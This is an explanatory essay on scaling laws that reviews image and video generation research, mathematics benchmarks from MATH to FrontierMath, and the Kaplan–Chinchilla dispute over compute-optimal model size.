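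Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* that autoregressive image models lagged significantly behind diffusion models. They attributed this largely to reading a picture row by row, like a line of text. Each patch of a picture depends on the patches around it, including those that come later in that order, and two patches that touch vertically end up far apart in the sequence. A model trained this way also cannot fill in the top of a picture from the bottom. Generation is slow as well, because with ordinary attention the computation grows with the sixth power of the picture's side length in tokens, so doubling the side length multiplies the computation by 64.

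Their alternative, VAR, generates a picture from coarse to fine. A compression network first encodes the picture as a series of grids, from a single token for the whole image to a detailed grid. The Transformer then predicts each grid from all the coarser ones, producing all of the grid's tokens at once. Computation now grows with the fourth power of the image's side length, so doubling the side takes 16 times as much. VAR is still autoregressive and trains on cross-entropy loss.

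Tian and colleagues tested VAR on 256 × 256 ImageNet pictures and measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for a closer match. Their row-by-row baseline scored 18.65. VAR scored 1.73 and generated pictures about 20 times faster. A VAR model with two billion parameters also beat diffusion Transformers with three and seven billion. Real pictures that the team had set aside scored 1.78, so the best models had reached the limit of what FID can distinguish. The loss again followed power laws, with correlations of about −0.998.

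Tian and colleagues reported that VAR was the first GPT-type model to generate better images than strong diffusion Transformers. They compared the models on generating images from ImageNet categories, a much narrower task than generating them from any written description. Research on plain pixel prediction continued, as in the 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, but the main commercial systems used other methods. Tian and colleagues cited Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora as examples built on diffusion Transformers.

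After the October 2020 results, the Transformer remained useful for images, as did the practice of fitting power laws to larger and larger models. Generating a picture as a sequence of tokens held up less well. The 2020 fits could not have shown this, because a smooth fall in one method's loss does not show whether another method will produce better pictures for the same compute.

### Why video lagged behind text

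By 2024, language models had already had a large effect on the real world, while video generation was still mostly used for entertainment. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* that both text and video are plentiful on the internet, and that video records physical information that is hard to put into words. Video might therefore have been expected to teach a model things that text cannot.

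The robotics researcher Sergey Levine offered an explanation in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025). He suggested that language models may acquire their abilities by observing the products of human minds and copying how those minds work, rather than by learning about the world as people do. A video model has no such shortcut and has to work out its concepts from what it sees.

In an interview published as *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (Patel, 2025), Levine gave the example of a camera looking out of a window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. Text already concentrates on what people care about, but a model that tries to predict everything in this scene could put enormous effort into the physics of clouds before it learned anything about how people behave in a crowd.

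The caption experiment suggests how large this problem can be. If a caption changes the loss on a picture by only about a tenth of one percent, a model can improve its loss a great deal without learning much that a person would mention. The ImageNet result is more encouraging, because the classifier was still getting useful information after most of the easy reductions in pixel loss had been made. Levine's argument would explain why models need so much scale to learn that information, but it does not establish that scaling will fail.

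Levine was hopeful that robots could get around the problem, because a robot's job determines which parts of a scene matter. He compared this to the difference between watching a year of sport with no purpose and watching it after learning that one is about to play tennis. He did not think a purpose alone would solve everything. He also said that adding web data to robot training already helped robots handle new situations.

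*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), a paper from Meta and New York University, uses the same allegory of the cave to argue for more visual training. According to The Decoder, it describes text as a lossy compression of reality and warns that high-quality text is running out. Levine and the Meta team agree that language models work from a human summary of the world. Levine thinks this explains why the models advanced so quickly, while the Meta team sees it as a limit that visual data could help remove.

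### What video and image generators could do by 2026

The strongest evidence against a lasting gap came a few months after Levine's essay. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3, a video generator made by their own company, Google DeepMind. They gave it a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second video. "Zero-shot" means performing a task from an instruction alone, without training for it. Across 18,384 videos, they tried 62 tasks informally and measured seven more closely. Veo 3 could outline objects, remove backgrounds, imitate simple physics and move a dot through a maze, though it had been trained to generate video.

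The quantitative tests compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. On 5 × 5 mazes, Veo 3 found a valid path in at least one of ten attempts 78% of the time, against 14% for Veo 2. When asked to separate the animals in a picture and line them up, Veo 3 produced the right number of animals up to 93% of the time within ten attempts, while Veo 2 did no better than chance. Specialised models were still ahead on the older vision tasks. In edge detection, for instance, Veo 3 scored 0.77 with ten attempts, compared with 0.90 for the best dedicated system.

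Several features of the study make Veo's abilities look more reliable than they were. Many scores count the best of ten attempts, and in the informal tests Wiedemer and colleagues treated any success in twelve tries as a sign of ability. Results also depended on the wording of the prompt, with a gap of 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts on one symmetry task. A language model rewrites each prompt before Veo receives it, and the team thought the language model had probably solved some of the tasks itself, such as Sudoku. They found that a language model on its own could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles and robot navigation from the picture, so that explanation is less likely for those tasks.

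Veo 2 and Veo 3 are successive products that may differ in more than size, so comparing them does not show that a lower loss or scale alone caused the improvement.

Wiedemer and colleagues suggested that a video model reasons frame by frame, much as a language model can work through a problem in written steps. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) found a different mechanism in diffusion video models. Early in denoising, the model generates several possible moves at once, such as several routes through a maze. It drops the weaker ones in the middle steps and settles on one near the end. If that is right, making a video longer does not give the model more reasoning steps.

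Tests from 2026 showed that these abilities were real but unreliable. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has 27 kinds of task, such as untying a knot or moving through a maze without crossing walls. To score near 100, a model must finish the task and follow the rules throughout.

| Video model | Availability | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | Commercial | 51.0 |
| Kling 3.0 | Commercial | 44.0 |
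| Sora 2 | Commercial | 36.7 |
| Veo 3.1 | Commercial | 32.0 |
| Wan 2.2 | Open | 21.6 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Open | 19.1 |

The scores include partial credit, so Seedance 2.0 did not solve half the tasks. He and colleagues also chose tasks that at least one current model could solve and at least one could not, which keeps the scores away from both extremes. They found that models failed more often on line drawings and diagrams than on realistic pictures, so some earlier tests may have been too harsh. They also found that later denoising steps mostly refined the model's first guess and seldom corrected a mistake in it.

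The gap between how a video looks and whether it makes sense was widest in other tests. In *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), Sora 2 Pro scored 85.5% for the visual quality of its process, but video models often broke the logical rules of the tasks. *How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) reports that even leading models such as Seedance 2.0 had success rates below 25% on tasks that depend on logic and close to zero on interactive ones. A model can get most of a video's pixels right and still move a piece through a wall. That error may involve only a few pixels, so it may barely affect a loss averaged over the whole video even though it ruins the solution.

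Results on perception are more favourable to generative training. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) describes Vision Banana, a version of the commercial image generator Nano Banana Pro that was given a little extra training to answer vision tasks with pictures, for example by colouring in each object. Vision Banana matched or beat the best existing systems on tasks involving flat images and on those involving depth and three-dimensional shape. It still made pictures about as well as the original, winning 53.5% of comparisons with it on one test and 47.8% on another.

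Because the extra training was so light, the team concluded that the generator already had most of the visual understanding it needed. Henighan and colleagues had inferred much the same from ImageNet six years earlier, but the new work covered a much wider range of tasks and used pictures of practical size. In *Open Vision Banana*, Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) have since adapted open image generators in a similar way with public data, which lets outside researchers vary the training and check what matters. Vision Banana started from a single finished generator, so its results cannot show how much of this visual understanding a smaller model with a higher loss would have had.

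## Mathematics: what was tested and what followed

A mathematics question determines its answer, whereas a sentence or a video can usually continue in many ways. To predict the answer reliably, a model has to carry out a procedure, such as long division or solving an equation. Henighan and colleagues included mathematics to see how general the scaling law was, because they thought it was a rather different task from predicting text or pictures. It was also the domain closest to what people usually mean by reasoning, so steady improvement there would be stronger evidence about AGI than better predictions of pixels.

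### A generator of school problems

The problems came from a program that Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues wrote at DeepMind and described in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019). They started from a national school curriculum for pupils up to 16, left out geometry, and added topics that test algebra. One question gives the functions f(x) = 2x + 3, h(x) = −5x − 8 and g(x) = 7x − 4 and asks for the result of applying f, then h, then g. Putting f into h gives −10x − 23, and putting that into g gives −70x − 165. Each step is easy, but the solver has to apply the functions in the right order and carry the intermediate result forward. A model gets credit only if its answer matches the correct one character for character.

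The program usually generates the answer first and works backwards to a question, because random questions tend to be trivial or have unwieldy answers. It can also combine problem types. For example, a problem may require finding the larger of two numbers, one of which is the solution of an equation.

A difficulty setting controls how many different problems the program can generate, for example by widening the range of numbers it uses. There are roughly 1,000 possible problems at level 3 and roughly 10 billion at level 10. The models trained on levels 3 to 10 in equal shares. Henighan and colleagues then made test sets for every level from 1 to 19, so nine of the 19 levels were harder than any in the training data.

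### Larger models and harder problems

On these test sets, the loss fell fairly smoothly as model size increased, following a power law plus a constant. The exponent and the constant varied with the difficulty level. Larger models did better on harder problems, including those above level 10.

Henighan and colleagues then compared models of different sizes at points in training where they had the same training loss, such as a large model early in training and a smaller one late in training. These models performed almost identically at every difficulty level. Larger models did better because they reached a lower training loss, and the team found no separate gain in generalisation from size.

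At equal training loss, larger networks did no better than smaller ones on unfamiliar problems. This is evidence against the hope that large networks would discover the general procedure for, say, multiplication, while small ones relied on shortcuts that work only for familiar numbers. Size still helped, since only the larger models reached the lowest losses. But gains on unfamiliar problems tracked gains on the training problems, so a forecaster could not count on size without lower training loss to improve a model's performance on problems unlike its training data. The largest network in this family had only 3.2 billion parameters, which leaves open whether much larger ones behave differently.

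Performance also had a kink at level 10, the edge of the training range, and then declined smoothly as problems became harder. The team took the kink as a sign of some overfitting.

A small experiment with GPT-3 models showed how arithmetic ability can develop as models grow. When the question was 6 times 4, the smallest models gave more probability to small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger models gave more to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest chose 24 with high probability. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly across these stages.

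### Weaknesses of the experiment

The models could have memorised the easy problems. Even the shortest training runs covered about 130 billion characters, enough for some 700 million problems of the maximum length. An eighth of the problems came from level 3, which has so few distinct problems that the same ones would have recurred many times, whereas a given problem from level 9 or 10 might never have appeared.

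The test on problems within the training range was also flawed, because it could include problems the models had seen in training. Saxton and colleagues had designed their fixed files so that at most 2% of the test questions would also appear in training, but Henighan and colleagues generated new problems throughout training and did not remove those that matched the test set. Only the harder problems were certain to be new to the models. Henighan's team suspected that memorisation had distorted the trends within the training range, and the training loss did not follow a power law very well. Memorisation also affects the comparison at equal training loss, because two models could reach the same loss with different mixtures of memorised answers and procedures that work. Models with equal training loss had similar results on the harder problems, which suggests that the mixtures did not differ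 much.

The team left two problem types out of the trends. Both asked for the probability of drawing certain letters at random without replacement, with more letters drawn than in training. Larger models got more of these problems right than some smaller ones but had a worse loss. This can happen when a model is very confident in its wrong answers. Giving the correct answer a probability of one in a million gives a loss of 13.8 nats, compared with 0.7 for a probability of one half, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct answers. The exclusion was reasonable because these two types would have dominated the average, but it makes the published trend smoother than the full set of results.

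The irreducible loss should be zero here, but it was 0.14 nats per character when fitted against compute and 0.28 when fitted against model size. At 0.14 nats per character, a model typically gives a five-character answer a probability of about 50%, and at 0.28 only about 25%. The two fits therefore give different predictions of how well an unlimited model would do on the harder problems.

### Problems written for people

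Five months later, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) argued that generated problems tested calculation rather than problem-solving. Large Transformers could already solve most of them, apart from those with astronomically large numbers. The MATH dataset contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, where the solver has to find the right approach before calculating. In one, the solver must count the different pairs Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles. The arithmetic is easy once the solver sees that two yellow marbles count as one pair and that there are six pairs of different colours, which makes seven.

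The models solved few of the test problems. GPT-2 models given extra training on millions of practice problems scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. The full GPT-3, without that extra training, scored 5.2%. University students worked on 20 of the test problems by hand for an hour. One who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

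Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% accuracy, assuming that accuracy rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size. The GPT-2 results give about 1.3 percentage points per tenfold increase, so the remaining 33 points would take about 26 increases. Correcting measurement error alone would not have fixed the forecast, since even twice the slope would have required around 10²² parameters. They concluded that scaling alone was impractical and that progress would need new algorithms.

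"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" tested whether it helped to have the model write out a solution before giving its answer. This lowered the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 model from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake made the later steps wrong too. The researchers expected written steps to become useful once models made fewer mistakes.

In October 2021, a team at OpenAI published GSM8K, an easier set of 8,500 school word problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Four of the team had worked on the scaling study of October 2020. The team asked people to write the problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on these problems and let the models use a calculator. By a similar straight-line extrapolation, a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters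 to solve 80% of the problems, over 50,000 times as many as GPT-3 has.

Cobbe and colleagues considered that too expensive and looked for a method that would improve faster. They had the model write 100 solutions to each problem, and a second network, the verifier, chose the one it rated most likely to be correct. They trained the verifier on solutions labelled by whether they reached the right final answer. This improved accuracy by about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With more than 400 candidate solutions per problem, accuracy fell because the search began to find wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

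Writing out the steps now helped a great deal. A model with six billion parameters scored 20.6% when it wrote out its work and 5.2% when it had to answer immediately. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that OpenAI's system scored 55% on the test, slightly below the 60% scored by a group of children aged nine to twelve. OpenAI's researchers were delighted with the result.

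### What happened to the extrapolations

The forecast for MATH failed within 16 months. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) presented Minerva, which Google made by training its PaLM language models further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The team preserved the formulas, which ordinary processing of web pages often damages. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, scored 33.6%, and 50.3% when the team took the most common final answer from 64 solutions per problem. A version with 62 billion parameters also passed 40% by majority vote, with about a trillion trillion times fewer parameters than the extrapolation had required.

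Majority voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but few ways to get it right, so correct answers tend to agree. GPT-4 passed 40% without it, scoring 42.5% on its first attempt, according to *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (2023).

The table shows how these changes affected the benefit of size. The last column is arithmetic from the published scores.

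| Models | Parameters | MATH accuracy, smallest to largest | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with practice problems, immediate answer | 0.1 to 1.5 billion | 5.4% to 6.9% | 1.3 points |
| PaLM | 8 to 540 billion | 1.5% to 8.8% | 4 points |
| Minerva, one attempt | 8 to 540 billion | 14.1% to 33.6% | 11 points |
| Minerva, majority vote | 8 to 540 billion | 25.4% to 50.3% | 14 points |

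The fairest comparison is between PaLM and Minerva, which had the same sizes and design. Training on technical data helped so much that the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, but large models gained more percentage points from it than small ones. The table may understate the benefit of size, because the largest Minerva was trained on only 26 billion tokens of the new data, compared with 164 billion for the smallest.

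Different problems benefited from different changes. On GSM8K, further training on technical text raised the largest model's score only from 56.5% to 58.8%, while majority voting raised it to 78.5%. Without a calculator, Minerva came close to the 80% that Cobbe and colleagues had projected would require a model over 18,000 times larger.

The Minerva result also surprised professional forecasters. Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created MATH, commissioned a forecasting contest in August 2021. His *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The Minerva result appeared on the day the forecasts came due. The best earlier published score that Lewkowycz and colleagues could cite was 6.9%, so the same forecast would have looked too optimistic if the deadline had been one day earlier.

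Forecasts improved once people had seen the jump in MATH scores. A year later, the best score was 69.6%, close to the middle of Steinhardt's new forecast in *AI forecasting two years in*. The median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was somewhat higher, at 76.3%.

Models later also improved through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the methods behind correct answers more likely. Mint attributes much of the later progress to the ability to check mathematical answers in this way. Unlike the training of 2020, this method aims for a correct final answer rather than a good prediction of the next character in an existing text. It also lets a model create its own practice solutions, so people need to write fewer of them.

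### Where mathematics stood in October 2026

By 2026, researchers needed much harder tests. One is FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems from professional mathematicians, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 contains the 43 most difficult problems.

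Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in an earlier version of Tier 4, and Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for the later GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch then corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so later scores are not strictly comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the revised set, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, which cites Epoch's results. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model scored 98%, equivalent to missing one problem.

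OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier Tier 4, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. The results for GPT-5.4 Pro showed no sign of an advantage. It solved 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI and 25% of the others, a difference that Epoch AI did not find statistically significant. GPT-5.4 Pro is older than Astra, so its results cannot show whether Astra had an advantage.

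Problems with no known solution are still much harder. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. The models had no internet access, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* points out that a model whose training data ended before August could not have learned a solution from that data.

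In early October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave each system 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help. The problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages, and 30 experts graded the systems' anonymous solutions. Astra on its own solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, which is built around Astra and uses much more computation, solved nine for $1,888. A system based on the open model Kimi K3 solved none.

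Palazzolo reports in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that OpenAI has also released 722 papers with AI-created solutions. But a collection of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed. Partly for this reason, Adamczewski and Bloom made their benchmark to test every model on the same problems with the same budget.

### How much of this the 2020 law predicted

Larger models kept getting better at mathematics, as the October 2020 law implied they would. Better training data also helped Minerva a great deal, which fits the comparison at equal training loss. If performance on new problems depends on how well a model has learned its training data, better data should improve that performance considerably.

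The law did not predict the pace because it describes only the loss, which can worsen even as accuracy improves. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same word problems, its loss on the test problems soon began to rise, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. The 2021 extrapolations avoided this problem by using accuracy directly, but they assumed that the method would stay the same.

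Much of the later progress came from changes the law did not cover, including written reasoning, choosing among many attempts, and reinforcement learning. OpenAI credits Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, without separating their contributions. Scale probably still mattered, since larger models in the Minerva experiments gained more from technical training and voting. Extrapolating the 2020 curve would have correctly predicted improvement but given no basis for expecting research-level mathematics by 2026.

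The law also does not predict which mathematical skills will improve with scale. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes SOOHAK, a test that includes 99 problems deliberately flawed by missing assumptions or contradictions. Larger models and longer reasoning steadily improved scores on valid problems, but not the ability to recognise flawed ones. No model in the test, which predates Astra, identified half of the flawed problems.

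## The best model size for a given amount of compute

The compute fits describe the lowest loss achievable with each amount of compute, but a developer reaches that loss only by choosing the right model size. The same compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many.

Henighan and colleagues found the optimal model size from the compute frontier. Each point on the frontier comes from a model of a particular size, and the team plotted those sizes against compute. In every domain the points followed a pure power law,

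N_opt ∝ C^β

where N_opt is the optimal number of parameters, C is the compute, and β is the exponent. The last column of the table is arithmetic from the published fits. The language figures come from Kaplan and colleagues.

| Data | Exponent β | Best size at one petaflop-day |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.73 | 1.3 billion |
| Pictures, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.64 | 310 million |
| Pictures, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.75 | 310 million |
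| Pictures, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.65 | 210 million |
| Pictures, 64 × 64 pixels, coarse codes | 0.64 | 280 million |
| Pictures, 64 × 64 pixels, fine codes | 0.70 | 260 million |
| Captioned pictures, picture from text | 0.70 | 260 million |
| Captioned pictures, text from picture | 0.72 | 180 million |
| Video | 0.71 | 300 million |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 110 million |

The exponent β, which relates the best model size to compute, was close to 0.7 for every kind of data, even though the loss exponents for pictures, video and mathematics ranged from 0.10 to 0.19. The team had not expected β to be largely independent of the kind of data, and this surprised them more than the law for the loss did. The best model sizes for a given amount of compute were also similar, except that the best language model was at least four times larger than the best model in any other domain.

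### What the exponent implies for data

The exponent for model size also determines how much data to use. At six operations per parameter for each token, a training run on D tokens takes C = 6ND. When N grows as C^β, the number of tokens has to grow as C^(1−β). Compute in turn grows as N^(1/β), so

D ∝ N^((1−β)/β)

At β = 0.7 the exponent is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.4. This assumes that the model is trained on each token only once. If it is trained on the data several times, the dataset can be even smaller.

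With 100 times the compute, the best model would have about 25 times as many parameters (100^0.7) and would train on about 4 times as many tokens (100^0.3). The lowest exponent in the table gives 19 times the parameters and 5 times the tokens, and the highest gives 32 times the parameters and 3 times the tokens.

Henighan and colleagues therefore repeated the January study's advice to spend most extra compute on larger models, and acknowledged that this somewhat contradicted conventional wisdom. They also warned that they had not yet trained models at the scale where the rule would call for far fewer tokens than parameters.

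### Two laws that cannot both hold

The rule leads to a contradiction, which Kaplan and colleagues had noticed for text and the October 2020 team found again for images of 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 pixels. The compute law gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, and the data law gives the lowest loss for a given amount of data, with as many passes over the data as help. A model that goes through a dataset once cannot do better than the best result possible with that dataset, so the data law sets a lower limit on the loss in the compute law. But because the rule has data grow so slowly, the compute law eventually predicts a loss below that limit.

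For language, the compute law predicts that loss falls with an exponent of 0.050 as compute, C, grows. The best-sized runs use data that grow only as C^0.27, and the data law has an exponent of 0.095, so the lowest loss the data allow falls with an exponent of 0.27 × 0.095, or about 0.026. With each tenfold increase in compute, the predicted loss falls by 11%, but this lower limit falls by only 6%. On logarithmic axes, these are straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross. Beyond the crossing, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data allow.

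By that point the compute law, the data law or the rule for model size must have failed, but Henighan and colleagues didn't know which. They also couldn't locate the crossing precisely, because changing the exponent for model size by only 5% moved it a long way.

Larger models learn more from each token, so their loss after a single pass through the data comes closer to the limit. The researchers hypothesized that if this continues, a large enough model will learn everything it can in one pass, and the compute curve will then bend to follow the data curve. Under this hypothesis, the compute law had looked so steep because small models used their data inefficiently and larger models reduced that inefficiency. The researchers added that the best balance between model size and data might eventually change.

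In *the scaling "inconsistency"*, the blogger nostalgebraist found this argument intuitive and took it to mean that the trend would soon "switch over" to one in which the amount of data limits performance. Nostalgebraist also concluded that if the laws hold for pictures and mathematics too, they must reflect something more fundamental than the statistics of text.

### The correction for language

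Hoffmann and colleagues measured the optimal size of language models again in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one method, they fixed the amount of compute, trained models of several sizes until they had used it up, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. They repeated this for several amounts of compute to measure how the best size grows with compute.

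"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) found that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power near 0.5. With 100 times the compute, the best model has about 10 times the parameters and trains on about 10 times the tokens. Under the earlier rule, with an exponent near 0.7, it would have about 25 times the parameters and train on about 4 times the tokens.

The team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data. It outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. This is stronger evidence than a fitted exponent alone, because the smaller model did better on tasks and not just on the loss.

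A formula for the loss explains where an exponent near 0.5 comes from. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted

L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^p + B/D^q

where the second term is the loss from having too few parameters and the third is the loss from having too few tokens. For a fixed amount of compute, D = C/(6N), so a larger model reduces the second term and increases the third. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best size, which grows as C^(q/(p+q)). If p and q are equal, the exponent is exactly 0.5. If q is larger than p, extra data reduce their part of the loss faster than extra parameters reduce theirs, so the number of parameters has to grow faster to keep up.

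When p and q are equal, the best number of tokens per parameter also stays constant at (B/A)^(1/p) as compute grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that p ≈ 0.35 and B ≈ 2.85A would give the familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

The constants are less certain than the rule. Hoffmann and colleagues published p = 0.339 and q = 0.285, which give an exponent of 0.46. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reanalysed the fit and got constants that give 0.51.

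OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters with 3,640 petaflop-days of compute, which corresponds to about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

The new exponent also removes most of the contradiction between the language laws. If data grow as C^0.5, the limit from the data law falls with an exponent of 0.5 × 0.095, or 0.048, almost the same as the 0.050 of the compute law. The two lines are nearly parallel, so any crossing is much further away. In the Chinchilla formula they're exactly parallel. So for language, the flaw was probably in the rule for model size. nostalgebraist was right that data would matter more than the 2020 advice suggested, but more data would already have helped developers before the trend changed.

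### Why the two language studies disagreed

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song trace most of the disagreement to the token and position tables that Kaplan and colleagues left out of their parameter counts. These tables grow in proportion to the network's width, while the rest grows with roughly the cube of the width if depth increases too. The tables' share of the parameters therefore falls from most of a small model to very little of a large one.

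Pearce and Song fitted a formula to the sizes of the Chinchilla models:

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N excludes the tables. When N is one million, the whole model has 5.7 million parameters. When N is 100 million, the whole model has 122 million. The counted part has grown 100 times and the model itself only 21 times. Leaving the tables out of the compute also makes small models look cheaper than they are, so they appear to be the best choice for small budgets. Together, these errors make the best size seem to rise faster than it does.

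To measure the effect, they used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for 20 models with between 790 and 1.58 billion parameters, the range that Kaplan and colleagues had covered. When they left the embedding tables out of the count, the exponent was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the reanalysed ones. They also trained five very small models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with the tables counted and 0.74 without them.

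Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used larger experiments in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysing over 900 training runs with models of up to 901 million parameters. They began with a set-up close to that of Kaplan and colleagues and changed it step by step, using two collections of web text. Their starting exponent was 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues had measured before correcting for compute wasted on overly large batches. The familiar 0.73 includes that correction.

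| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decline matched to each run as well | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Last layer counted, shorter warm-up, tuned settings, constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Leaving out the last layer, which gives the probabilities for the next token, understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. This error is closely related to the problem that Pearce and Song identified.

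During the warm-up at the start of training, the learning rate rises to its maximum. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 updates, or about 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. For the smaller models, that was at least as long as the best run should have lasted, so they had to train on extra tokens to finish it. The measured best number of tokens was therefore too high for small compute budgets and rose slowly as compute increased, which made it look as if almost all extra compute should go into larger models. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

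The remaining difference came from settings such as the batch size. With the original batches, the best run for a small model lasted only a few hundred updates, which was probably too few. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size, and got an exponent very close to 0.5.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead suspected the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule, so shorter runs ended before the learning rate had fallen much. Matching the schedule to each run lowered the loss, but reduced the exponent only from about 0.60 to 0.57. The set-up that finally gave an exponent of 0.5 did not lower the learning rate during training.

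### What the agreement across domains had shown

Henighan and colleagues also left the embedding tables out of their parameter counts and used a warm-up of 3,000 updates for every model, but they tuned the settings of their smaller models. Porian and colleagues tried this combination on language, with tuned settings but the original counting method and warm-up, and measured an exponent of 0.717. Methods like those of Henighan and colleagues therefore give about 0.7 for language, even though the better estimate is about 0.5.

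That makes the agreement much weaker evidence of a common law. If a method pushes every measurement up towards 0.7, domains with quite different true exponents could appear to agree. The shared form of the loss curves can still support nostalgebraist's conclusion about something more fundamental than text, but the shared value of β adds little support.

Subtracting 0.2 from all the exponents would be a mistake, though, because the counting error depends on how many different tokens there are. A picture model that predicts colour values chooses among only 256. In the smallest model of October 2020, which had a width of 32, the last layer had about 8,000 parameters and the rest of the network had 12,000. Two sizes up, the last layer added only 4% to the rest of the network. A language model of the same width as that larger model would need 6.4 million parameters in its last layer to choose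 among 50,257 tokens, eight times as many as the rest of the picture network had.

The warm-up also differed when measured in tokens. With 128 examples per update, 3,000 updates came to 74 million tokens for 8 × 8 pictures and 1.57 billion for video, which matched the language study. The known errors in counting and warm-up don't account for the pattern of exponents. They would make the exponent higher for video than for small pictures, and it was, at 0.71 compared with 0.64 for 8 × 8 pictures. But 16 × 16 pictures had the highest exponent, 0.75, with only 256 colour values and a warm-up about a fifth as long as video's. Only new measurements could settle how far off each exponent was. In 2024, Porian and colleagues still described it as an open problem whether the Chinchilla rule holds for vision.

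### Later measurements for pictures and mixed data

Yan and colleagues also remeasured this exponent with their raw-pixel models. For 32 × 32 images, the model size that minimized prediction loss grew with compute as C^0.55, compared with C^0.65 in 2020. With 100 times the compute, the best model would have about 13 times the parameters and use 8 times the data, while the 2020 fit gives 20 times the parameters and 5 times the data.

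They attribute the higher 2020 figure to its use of losses from the middle of long runs. That may be part of the reason, but the language experiments suggest there are others, because the matching correction there changed the exponent by only about 0.03.

Yan and colleagues also repeated the fits for ImageNet classification and picture completion. For classification, they added a simple classifier to the frozen network. For completion, the model filled in the bottom half of a picture, and the team compared the statistics of the results with those of real pictures. The best model size grew as C^0.56 for classification and C^0.49 for completion. They suggest that completion requires more varied data because the model has to get textures right as well as objects.

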